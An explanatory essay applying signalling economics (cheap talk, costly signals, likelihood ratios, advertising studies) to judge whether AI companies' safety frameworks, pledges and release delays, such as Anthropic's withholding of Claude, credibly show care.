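# Telling credible AI safety commitments from cheap talk

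## What AI labs promise and when a promise tells outsiders anything

The companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have said at various times that they will hold a model back, release it slowly or stop building it if it proves dangerous. Some have done so. Voluntary restraint is a company's choice to delay, limit or forgo building or releasing an AI model when no law requires it. The companies give safety as the reason, but outsiders can see only the promise or the delay, not the motive. A company that cares little about safety still has reason to sound concerned, because a reputation for care attracts customers and may deter regulators. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s under the name of signalling. They ask how one party can learn what only another knows, when the other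 gains from being believed.

### The kinds of commitment

The weakest commitment is a public statement. By November 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all said publicly how they would like governments to regulate advanced AI. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the five positions under the heading "A variety of proposals without clear rules".

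A safety framework is more definite. It is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic issued its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and had reached version 3.4 by the listing in METR's *Published company policies*. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

Companies also make joint pledges. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks within limits set in advance.

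A release decision is an act rather than a promise. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the danger of misuse, and released the full model that November. A company can also build restraint into its corporate structure. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no stock in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The idea is that directors not chosen by shareholders will find it easier to refuse what shareholders want.

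### What the safety frameworks contain

Twelve companies had published a frontier safety framework by September 2026, when Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had listed the same number the previous December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The other eight of the twenty Seoul signatories have not published one. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that have published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

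Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. OpenAI's, for example, sets two levels for biological weapons. A model reaches "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice with a basic relevant technical background make a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, among other possibilities, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. Most companies' frameworks cover three dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

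METR counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of nine elements, as of December 2025:

| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Some internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 |
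| Ability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

A company can satisfy the three elements common to all twelve policies in many ways. Three of the policies have no element that would oblige the company to stop a release, and four have none that would oblige it to stop development. METR is not a neutral party, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, but its count is easy to check against the texts. The count is also becoming outdated. According to Zhu's corpus, six of the twelve companies revised their frameworks in 2026, and Anthropic's revision loosened its earlier commitments to act alone.

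Having a framework is also a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks and found a median score of about 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would reach only 54%. The wording was often so vague that a reader could not determine whether a company had kept its commitments. By July 2026 five of the largest developers had issued fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigns on AI risk and grades strictly, but its criticism is much the same as that of the 2025 paper.

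Frameworks are also no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that it affects roughly five to eight companies. The law lists the topics a framework must address but leaves most of the substance to the company.

### Who has to judge, and what a mistake costs

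Regulators decide whether to write binding rules or rely on a company's own policy. Customers choose whose model to build on, and investors estimate how much legal and political risk a company carries. Employees, who see more than outsiders though rarely everything, decide whether to stay and whether to warn anyone. Rivals decide whether they can slow down too without falling behind.

Outsiders can do harm by trusting a company too much or too little. A regulator who wrongly believes a company may postpone a law that the public needed, a customer may build on an unsafe product, and an employee may keep quiet. The damage may fall on people who had no part in the decision to trust the company. If nobody believes a company that really did give up revenue for safety, the company gains nothing from doing so, and its managers will have a harder time arguing for restraint when the next model is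 ready.

When an AI lab promises to take precautions, disbelief among its rivals may do the most harm. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that companies and governments that cannot tell whether others are taking precautions will cut corners for fear of falling behind, and that "it's easier to play it safe when you know others are doing so". He supports this with precedents rather than measurements, such as the on-site inspections through which nuclear powers checked each other's compliance with arms treaties. Brundage also recognizes that AI companies have reasons not to disclose everything, because the evidence that would convince an outsider can reveal trade secrets, users' private data or details that help a thief.

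### Three different questions

People debating these promises tend to mix up three questions: whether the company means the promise, whether it will keep it, and whether keeping it would reduce harm.

Whether a company means its promise, whether it keeps it, and whether keeping it makes anyone safer are separate questions. A chief executive may make a sincere promise that the company drops when the executive loses the job or money runs short. A cynical company may keep its promise to the letter because a court would punish it for breaking it. A company may also mean its promise and keep it without making anyone safer, because its tests miss the dangerous ability or a competitor releases an equally capable model a month later.

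Outsiders need different evidence to judge whether a company means a safety promise, whether it will keep it, and whether the promise will reduce harm. To judge whether the company means it, they need to see it do something that a company indifferent to safety would have avoided. The economics of signalling applies mainly to this question. Whether the company will keep the promise depends on who can change the policy and what the company would lose by breaking it. Vague wording does the most damage here, because nobody can show that a company broke a promise with no definite content. The effect on harm is largely a technical question about tests, safeguards and what other developers do.

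### When talk is worth something

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send, cannot be checked and binds nobody. It can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain why in *Cheap Talk* with an imaginary employer, Rayco, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows whether her ability is high or low. Suppose Sally would be bored in the easy job if her ability is high, and miserable in the demanding job if it is low. Rayco can just ask her, because a mistake would hurt her too and she has no reason to lie. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor her work, so she wants that job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

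Most real relationships lie somewhere between these two. The classic treatment, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), models an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, where the two have different preferences about what the receiver does. In every equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side gains by departing from, the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences grow more alike.

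Suppose a company knows the risk of its new model on a scale from 0 to 100. The regulator initially considers every level equally likely and responds to the average risk that the company's message implies. The company wants the regulator to believe a figure 10 points below the truth, and it dislikes a belief more the further it is from that figure, because an accident would hurt the company too. An exact number is useless to the regulator because the company would understate the risk, the regulator would correct for that, and the company would then understate it further.

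A company can still tell a regulator something useful with only two words, "low" and "high". Suppose "low" covers risks from 0 to 70, which average 35, and "high" covers risks from 70 to 100, which average 85. A company whose true risk is 75 would like the regulator to believe 65. If it says "low", the regulator believes 35, which is 30 points from what the company wants. If it says "high", the regulator believes 85, which is only 20 points away, so the company truthfully says "high". If the company's preferred figure is 25 points or more below the truth, no dividing line works. The company then says "low" whatever it knows, and the regulator learns nothing.

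How far to trust an AI company's unsupported word depends on the subject. A company that tells the government about an attempt to steal its model should probably be believed, because both want the thief stopped. But every developer wants customers and regulators to think it is careful, whether or not it is, so a bare statement that safety comes first carries almost no information, even when it is true.

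Farrell and Rabin note, however, that people lie less than game theory predicts. They suggest taking words at their usual meaning and then asking why the speaker would want the listener to believe them. Some statements that look like cheap talk also carry a legal risk if they are false. For example, a company that makes a false claim to investors in a securities filing can be sued.

### When cost is worth something

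The alternative to talk is a costly signal, an act that informs others because it costs more for a sender who lacks the claimed quality than for one who has it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced the idea, using education as its example. Suppose half of all workers produce 1 unit of value and half produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart when hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half, counting effort as well as money. Education in this example does not raise anyone's output.

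Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is a productive worker, and so pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. The less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so does not study. The more productive worker spends 0.75 to gain the same 1, and studies. The employer then finds that the educated hires are the productive ones and keeps paying the same way. Education separates the two groups because it costs the less productive worker more. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer could not use education to tell them apart, however expensive it was.

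In a simplified AI example, a careful lab gives heavy weight to the harm its models could do to others, and a careless lab gives it little. Their behaviour is separating when they act differently, so outsiders can tell which lab is which. It is pooling when they act alike, and then outsiders learn nothing from the act about which lab they are looking at, even if it was expensive.

Spence's model also has pooling outcomes, in which both groups get the same education. Suppose the employer pays 1.5, the average output, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Both groups are then better off getting the education. The less productive worker ends up with 1.1 and the more productive with 1.3, while either would get 1 without it. Since everyone has the qualification, nobody learns anything from it. Spence concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs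 that convey no information".

Twelve companies with very different safety records have published safety frameworks, and California requires the largest to do so. Outsiders can therefore learn little about how careful a company is from the fact that it has a framework. They may learn slightly more if a company promised in Seoul to write one and has not. The content of a framework, such as a definite condition for halting development, might still distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but only if abiding by such content would be a greater burden for the careless ones.

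Spence's model fits AI companies imperfectly. It covers only people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, whereas AI companies face the same regulators and customers with every new model and have a reputation to lose. Their words alone are therefore somewhat more credible than Spence's model implies. But their claims can also be harder to check. Spence's employer soon learns how productive each new worker is and can correct a mistaken belief before hiring again, while a regulator may never learn whether a model that a company withheld was dangerous.

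The model also doesn't determine how much proof is enough. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units of education would sort the workers equally well, but higher ones waste more. If half the workers are in each group and the requirement is 1.5, even the productive workers keep only 1.25 after paying for their education, less than the uniform wage of 1.5 they would get if nobody studied. Restraint by an AI company need not be pure waste, since a few months' delay can give its engineers time to repair a fault. But the repair and the proof are separate benefits, and a delay can bring only one of them.

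## Asking whether a careless lab would have done the same

An outsider who sees a company hold back an AI model can ask what a careless lab would have done with the same model, rivals and finances. The decision is evidence of care only if the careless lab would have been less likely to make it. In Spence's job market model, education is a greater burden for less productive workers, but a careful lab and a careless lab may lose the same revenue by withholding a model. In that case, the difference between them has to come from how much each minds the harm that a release would risk.

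Three quantities determine what each lab does. R is the revenue it loses by withholding. D is the weight it gives to the harm it avoids, expressed in money: the most it would give up to prevent that harm if nobody were watching. B is what it gains when others believe it is careful, for example through new customers or gentler regulators. The net cost of withholding is R − D, and a lab withholds when B is at least as large as its net cost. Withholding therefore separates the two types when

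careful lab's R − D ≤ B < careless lab's R − D.

### When an expensive delay is no evidence

Suppose withholding a model costs either lab $100 million in revenue. The careful lab would pay $70 million to avoid the harm and the careless lab only $10 million, so withholding has a net cost of $30 million for the careful lab and $90 million for the careless one. If a reputation for care is worth $50 million, the careful lab withholds the model and the careless lab releases it. The table shows what happens when only the revenue or only the value of the reputation changes (all figures in millions of dollars).

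| R | B | Careful lab's net cost | Careless lab's net cost | Who withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 30 | 90 | Careful lab only |
| 100 | 95 | 30 | 90 | Both |
| 40 | 50 | −30 | 30 | Both |
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 90 | Neither |

When B rises to 95, the careless lab also withholds, because the reputation is now worth more than the 90 it gives up. The delay still costs $100 million, but outsiders learn nothing from it. When B returns to 50 and R falls to 40, both labs withhold again. The careful lab would now do so even if nobody were watching, because it values the avoided harm more than the lost revenue. The careless lab does so because it gives up only 30 for a reputation worth 50.

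In the bottom row, where a reputation for care is worth only 20, even the careful lab releases, so it would be unfair to treat a company's release as proof of carelessness.

With B at 50, withholding separates the labs only when the lost revenue is above 60 and no more than 120. An outsider who knows that a delay was expensive still needs some idea of what the company stood to gain from looking careful. The same problem arises when firms spend heavily on advertising. The width of the range also depends on the gap between the two values of D. If the careless lab valued the avoided harm at 60 instead of 10, the width would shrink from 60 to 10.

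### How far to revise a belief

Real labs do not come in two exact types, and outsiders can only guess at R, D and B, so the question becomes how likely a careless lab would be to do the same thing. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a careful lab would take an action divided by the probability that a careless lab would.

Suppose 40 of 100 labs are careful. An outsider who knows nothing else about a particular lab should give it a 40% chance of being careful. If 80% of careful labs and 20% of careless labs would delay a certain kind of model, a delay has a likelihood ratio of 4. Then 32 careful labs and 12 careless ones delay. About 73% of those 44 labs are careful, so an outsider who sees a delay should raise the estimate from 40% to about 73%.

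Now suppose that 60% of careless labs would also delay, perhaps because the model has faults that would embarrass any lab. The ratio falls to 1.33. Now 36 careless labs delay alongside the 32 careful ones, so the outsider should raise their estimate that the lab is careful only from 40% to 47%. The test is about careless labs because the careful ones behave as before, and the whole difference comes from the careless ones.

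This is quickest to calculate with odds. A 40% chance is odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of about 2.67, or a probability of about 73%.

An outsider can multiply the likelihood ratios for two signs of care only if, among labs of the same type, those that show one sign are no more likely than the others to show the second. Suppose a lab delays a model and publishes a long report on its dangers, and each action has a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own. Multiplying by 4 twice raises the outsider's estimate that the lab is careful from 40% to 91%. But the delay and the report often come from one decision, such as a plan to present the company as responsible before it raises money, and then 91% is too high.

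Suppose that 30 of the 32 careful labs that delay also publish a report, as do 10 of the 12 careless labs that delay. Of the 40 labs that do both, 30 are careful, so an outsider who sees both signs should put the chance that the lab is careful at 75%, barely above the 73% that the delay alone justified. It is safer to ask, for each new sign, how much more likely it is to come from a careful lab than a careless one, given what the lab has already done. A press release, an interview and a blog post about the same delay usually count as one piece of evidence.

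Likelihood ratios also change as companies learn what impresses people. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) covers, among other topics, how hard it is to fake a signal of good intent and how perverse incentives change a signal's meaning over time. Careless labs will copy an act that outsiders reward, but only up to a point if outsiders notice the copying.

In the example where R is 40 and B is 50, both labs withhold because outsiders take every withheld model as proof of care. Suppose outsiders instead reward a lab in proportion to their belief, so that a 40% chance of being careful is worth 20. Copying means a net loss of 30 before the reward. If every careless lab copied, the reward would be 20 and copying would not be worthwhile, but if none copied, the reward would be 50 and it would be. Copying breaks even when careless labs withhold four times in nine, because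 outsiders then give a lab that withholds a 60% chance of being careful, which is worth exactly 30. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, so the delay is some evidence of care. How close real outsiders come to this depends on how quickly they find out about careless labs.

### Four ways to make a promise cost something

The sacrifice that makes a company's commitment credible can come at different times and under different conditions. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguished two ways a government can show that it means a threat. It can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that will lose it support at home if it backs down. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates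 a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that the logic ruling out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in when the sender takes a loss and whether that loss depends on what the sender does next. Combining these two differences gives four kinds.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | An AI example |
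|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building a facility to test models |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | Publicly promising not to release a model above a stated level of danger |
| Instalment | Later | No | Giving safety researchers a share of computing power every year |
| Reducible | At once | Yes, it recovers some or all of the cost by keeping the promise | Leaving a deposit with a trustee, who returns it if the company keeps its word |

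Many acts combine several kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of a country that builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost.

A tied-hands commitment, which penalizes a company for breaking its promise, suits a sincere company because it expects to keep the promise and avoid the penalty. A careless company has to count the penalty, since it expects to break the promise, or at least to want to. This works only if outsiders can tell that the company broke its word and the penalty is larger than what it gained.

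A sunk cost is the same for a careful lab and a careless one, so whether it separates them depends on which gains more from being believed. The worked example gave both labs the same B, but the careless lab's may be larger. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and concluded that sunk costs are poorly suited to the job. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from being left alone while it builds up its strength, so it will always be willing to bear the same cost and wait.

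Their argument concerns states that might come to dominate the world, and it only partly applies to companies, because a company remains subject to courts and customers. But a careless lab might well value trust more than a careful one, if it plans to use that trust to fend off a law that would restrict its next model. Suppose being believed careful is worth 95 to the careless lab and 50 to the careful one. If R is 100, both labs withhold.

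Instalment costs are also weak because the company can stop paying them. Jan Leike jointly led the OpenAI team that was supposed to work out how to control highly intelligent AI. He resigned in May 2024, and *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports his complaint that management had no intention of giving the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Anyone who had counted the whole promise as a cost on the day OpenAI made it would have given the company too much credit. Quek suggests that this sort of promise may also need a tied-hands cost, such as a penalty for missing a payment.

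Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising kinds. They discuss an escrow, in which a government would hand over assets and lose them if it broke its commitment. A lab could similarly deposit, say, $100 million and recover it after two years of keeping its testing promises. A lab that expects to keep them loses only the use of the money for those two years. But the deposit has to be larger than the profit from cheating, and Patell and Guest acknowledge that such arrangements are largely untried.

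### What people find convincing

Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read about an imaginary Country X that threatens to go to war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. The text rated one kind of cost at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

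| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more convincing only when X could get the cost back by keeping its word. A large cost made the threat clearly more convincing for sunk and reducible costs, and somewhat more convincing for tied hands. For instalments, the gain over a free threat was small enough that it could be due to chance, which fits the idea that people discount future payments.

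The experiments are far from AI policy, and they measure what people believe, not whether the belief is correct. The scores in the "cost of 0" column also differ by more than a point, although X pays nothing in any of them. The wording alone must have changed the answers, so it is safer to compare figures along a row than down a column. Still, participants gave X credit for a large sunk cost without being told whether a bluffing country would have paid it too. People may tend to respond to the size of a sacrifice without asking whether a careless lab would have made it too.

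### The GPT-4 system card and the delay of Claude

In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most of the paper is about governments, but one of its three case studies is about companies that release language models.

"Decoding Intentions" defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. That fits only two of the four kinds of signal the paper goes on to use, tied hands and reducible costs, because a sender pays sunk and instalment costs whatever it does. Some of the paper's examples also need care when applied to companies. It lists licensing and registration requirements for AI under sunk costs. A government that imposes such rules may well be showing its intentions, but a company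 that obeys them shows very little, because a careless lab has to obey them too.

The company case study compares two acts. One was OpenAI's release of a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. A system card describes a model's risks, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards it added. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the card as a real attempt to signal care, because OpenAI had spent time on it and had admitted to undesirable behaviour in its own product. They thought it had failed to persuade a wider audience because OpenAI's launch of the ChatGPT chatbot the previous November had set off a rush among competitors, which overshadowed the card.

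Anthropic had its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT appeared but did not release it until March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner presented this as restraint that Anthropic paid for in instalments, by giving up revenue for as long as it kept Claude off the market. They wrote that by waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic showed its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting".

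"Instalment cost" is a doubtful label for Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. Quek defines an instalment cost as one that the sender will incur in future whatever happens, but Anthropic had not committed itself to any further delay and could have released Claude at any time. Each month's lost revenue could not be recovered, so the delay is better described as a series of sunk costs. On that view, it is evidence about what Anthropic wanted in 2022, but a much weaker basis for predicting how long the company would hold back another model.

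Toner also sat on OpenAI's board, where her praise for a rival caused a dispute. The chief executive, Sam Altman, reprimanded her in an email for putting the company at risk while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, according to a New York Times report that Futurism summarised. He then tried to have her removed from the board. An unnamed source told the New Yorker that he misrepresented some directors' views to others in the process. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

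The board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. By Toner's account, the paper was not the main cause of the dismissal. She told an interviewer in 2024, as Hetzner reports, that the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman when the paper came out, and that his conduct afterwards further damaged their trust.

The quarrel offers some evidence about B, which is usually the hardest of the three quantities to observe. If the email was reported correctly, the head of a leading AI company thought a few unflattering pages in a policy paper could hurt the company with a regulator. The more a company worries about looking careless, the more it would presumably give up to look careful, and the less an outsider can infer from what it gave up.

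### Other explanations for the delay

Anthropic explained the delay in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published the month it released Claude. The company wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It began releasing Claude once the model was less far ahead of what the public could already use. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since put more weight on competition. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, he said on a podcast in early 2026 that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race, that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and that the company had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

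If Anthropic expected to lose little by waiting, a careless lab of the same size might have waited too. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *TIME*, reports that many people who worry about AI risk took the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money, and estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. But that estimate was made in hindsight, and a lab decides based on the revenue it expects. In the summer of 2022, no chatbot had yet shown how many people wanted one, and OpenAI was surprised by the success of ChatGPT, which it introduced as a research preview. Anthropic had about 50 employees and would have needed many more, along with a great deal of computing power, to serve millions of users.

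Anthropic may also have had more to gain than most from looking careful. Several of its early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members took catastrophic risk from AI seriously before most people did. Perrigo names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and reports that Sam Bankman-Fried invested $500 million through his cryptocurrency firm FTX. Any company that relied on such investors would have wanted to seem cautious. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company was betting that "a safer technology makes more money". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has described a "veneer of safety" that Anthropic used to market itself.

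The timing of Anthropic's explanation for the delay weakens the reputation theory. Anthropic did not publish it until March 2023, when the delay was ending, and a company that wanted credit from the public would have announced the delay while it lasted. If hardly anyone knew, B was close to zero, and a lab that withholds when B is zero must have a net cost of zero or less. Either it cared a great deal about the harm or it expected to lose very little money. The timing does not rule out the reputation theory, because a company can tell its investors things it does not tell the public. Nor is it evidence against the theory that Anthropic did not expect to lose much.

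The timing of Claude's release doesn't settle the question either. Once ChatGPT was out, withholding Claude could no longer prevent a race, so even a careful lab had less reason to wait. ChatGPT also revealed a huge market, so a lab that had been waiting for commercial reasons now had a strong reason to release. D fell and R rose in the same few weeks, so both kinds of lab would have released.

Documents from 2022 would help more than later interviews. If Anthropic's own forecasts from that summer showed large expected revenue from an early release, the explanation that waiting cost it little would mostly fail. Without those forecasts, an outsider has to guess. If a careful lab in Anthropic's position would have held back 60% of the time and a careless one 30%, the likelihood ratio is 2, and an outsider who thought it 40% likely that Anthropic was careful should move to 57%. Someone who thinks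 small, unprepared start-ups usually wait would raise the 30% and end up closer to 40%. The delay deserves some credit, but much less than one would expect from the billions of dollars involved.

Even a confident conclusion about Anthropic in 2022 would not settle what the company is like now. Patell and Guest warn that signalling models usually assume the sender's character stays fixed, while real decision-makers change their aims or leave. By the time of Perrigo's profile, Anthropic had grown from about 50 people to about 500 and had raised more than $7 billion. In 2026 it loosened its earlier commitments to act alone.

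The revenue at stake has also changed. In the worked example, the careful lab, with D at 70 and B at 50, withholds a model that would earn 120 and releases one that would earn 130, though it is equally careful in both cases. By April 2026, when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, the company had far more customers to disappoint than in 2022, when it had a single unreleased chatbot. It also had far more to gain from a reputation for caution.

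## What advertising shows about spending as proof

Companies have spent heavily on advertising for more than a century, and economists have measured the results. General Motors spent $2.14 billion advertising its cars and trucks in 2001 (Bagwell 2003, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*). Many advertisements contain almost no facts, yet buyers respond to them, so advertising is a favorable case for testing whether visible spending can prove quality. It also offers evidence about promises, because researchers have checked what changed after food and alcohol companies wrote codes to limit their own marketing.

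### How an empty advertisement can inform buyers

The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that buyers can learn about a product's quality from how much its seller spends on advertising, even when the ad's words are uninformative. His argument concerned experience goods, whose quality buyers discover only by using them. Anyone can claim to sell good soap, so the claim is cheap talk. But most people who try bad soap won't buy it again, so only a seller of good soap, who gets repeat purchases, can expect to earn back a very large advertising budget.

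Suppose a campaign persuades 100,000 people to try a new product that nobody would otherwise have bought, and each sale earns $10 after production costs. If the product is good, 80% of them buy it a second time, and if it is bad, 20% do. The seller of a good product earns $1.8 million before advertising costs, and the seller of a bad one earns $1.2 million. A campaign costing $1.5 million would leave the first seller $300,000 ahead and the second $300,000 behind, so only the first would run it. A campaign costing $1 million would be profitable for both, so buyers would learn nothing about the product's quality from it.

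The campaign is a sunk cost, and it works as a signal here because the better seller gains more from being believed.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts turned Nelson's idea into a formal model in 1986. Lai and Ng (2023), in *Does Competition Increase Advertising?*, set it out plainly before extending it. A firm knows whether its product is good or bad, and chooses a price and an advertising budget. Customers see both and decide whether to try the product. In the second period, only satisfied customers buy again. The good firm spends just enough to make imitation unprofitable:

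advertising budget = what a bad firm would earn if buyers thought it good − what a bad firm earns when buyers know it is bad.

Both amounts are profits before advertising costs. In the soap example, the bad seller earns nothing unless it advertises, so the good seller has to spend $1.2 million. If the bad seller could earn $300,000 by selling openly as a cheap brand, it would have less reason to pretend, and the good seller would need to spend only $900,000.

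The result depends on production costs. Suppose the bad product is cheaper to make, so that each sale earns the bad seller $20 instead of $10. The bad seller then takes in $2.4 million from the campaign and can outspend the good seller. Richard Schmalensee showed in 1978 that worse products may then get the heavier advertising if buyers respond to it. Bagwell notes that the buyers in Schmalensee's model are irrational, because they keep treating heavy advertising as a sign of quality when it indicates the opposite. But real buyers may also take a long time to notice this. An AI lab that skips safety work similarly saves money and reaches the market sooner, so it may have more to spend on looking careful.

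Repeat sales also matter less to a firm that may not survive to make them. If both sellers have only a 50% chance of lasting until the second sale, the good seller expects $1.4 million and the bad seller $1.1 million, so the range of budgets that separates them shrinks from $600,000 to $300,000. Lai and Ng found that a higher risk of failure can raise or lower the good firm's advertising. In one of their numerical examples it rises by 18%, and in another, where the good product costs only slightly more to make than the bad one, it falls by 1%. Similarly, a lab that expects a rival to overtake it within two years has less reason to protect a reputation whose benefits come later.

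Buyers also have to be able to tell a good product from a bad one after using it. Horstmann and MacDonald (1994), in *When Is Advertising a Signal of Product Quality?*, modelled a product that sometimes disappoints even when it is good and sometimes satisfies even when it is bad. In their equilibrium, neither price nor advertising signals the quality of a new product, and advertising can signal the quality of an established one only imperfectly. Under different assumptions, *Dissipative Advertising Signals Quality even without Repeat Purchases* shows that advertising can help to signal quality in a market with no second sale, provided that the firm's quality and its production costs are both uncertain. Theory therefore shows that spending can be proof, but evidence is needed to determine where it is.

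### What happens in real markets

The idea is hard to test because an advertisement reminds people that a product exists, describes it, and shows that someone paid, all at the same time. Sahni and Nair (2016), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, isolated the last of these effects by working with Zomato, a restaurant search service, on its Android app in 13 Asian cities in August and September 2014. The app had not carried advertising before.

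The experiment randomly assigned 265,975 users to three groups. The first saw ordinary search results. The second also saw listings for restaurants that advertised on Zomato's website, with nothing marking them as advertisements. The third saw the same extra listings in the same positions, labelled as advertisements, so any difference between the second and third groups must come from the label.

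| What users saw | Users | Visited the restaurant's page | Called the restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added listing | 44,233 | 0.83% | 0.030% |
| Added listing, no label | 44,637 | 1.10% | 0.031% |
| Added listing, labelled as an advertisement | 177,105 | 1.18% | 0.055% |

The unlabelled listing brought more visits to the restaurant's page but hardly any more calls. Adding the label raised calls by 77%. The label also raised page visits from 0.71% to 1.73% among users searching outside their usual city, who presumably knew less about the restaurants, but made little difference to other users' page visits. Signalling theory predicts this, because people with less information should rely more on a signal.

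The users also seem to have been right. Two years later, restaurants that had advertised during the experiment were rated 0.18 points higher, on a five-point scale, than restaurants that had the same rating in 2014 but had not advertised.

The 77% figure is less precise than it looks because the rate for the unlabelled group is based on only about 23 calls, though the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Not every call leads to a purchase either, although about 81% of a sample of 1,033 earlier calls came from people who meant to buy. A bigger limit for judging AI labs is that the label told users that a restaurant had paid but not how much, so the study doesn't show whether a larger payment is a better sign. The study, which Sahni and Nair published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2020, is still good evidence that people can treat paying for attention as a favourable sign.

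Studies that compare advertising budgets with product quality give a weaker result. The largest that Bagwell describes is by Caves and Greene, who in 1996 compared brands' rankings in the magazine *Consumer Reports* with their advertising spending in 196 product categories. They generally found no correlation, but they found a positive one for innovative goods and for goods that buyers judge partly by shopping around and partly by use.

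The timing of advertising is also a problem for the theory. A firm that advertises to prove the quality of a new product should spend most at the start and cut back as buyers find out for themselves. Tellis and Fornell studied 749 consumer businesses between 1970 and 1983 and found that the link between advertising and quality was stronger late in a product's life. This finding needs some caution because they measured quality by the businesses' own confidential assessments. *Is advertising a signal of product quality?* (Horstmann and MacDonald, 2003) examined the question in the market for compact disc players from 1983 to 1992. Lai and Ng cite that study to support their view that it is still debatable whether signalling explains advertising in practice.

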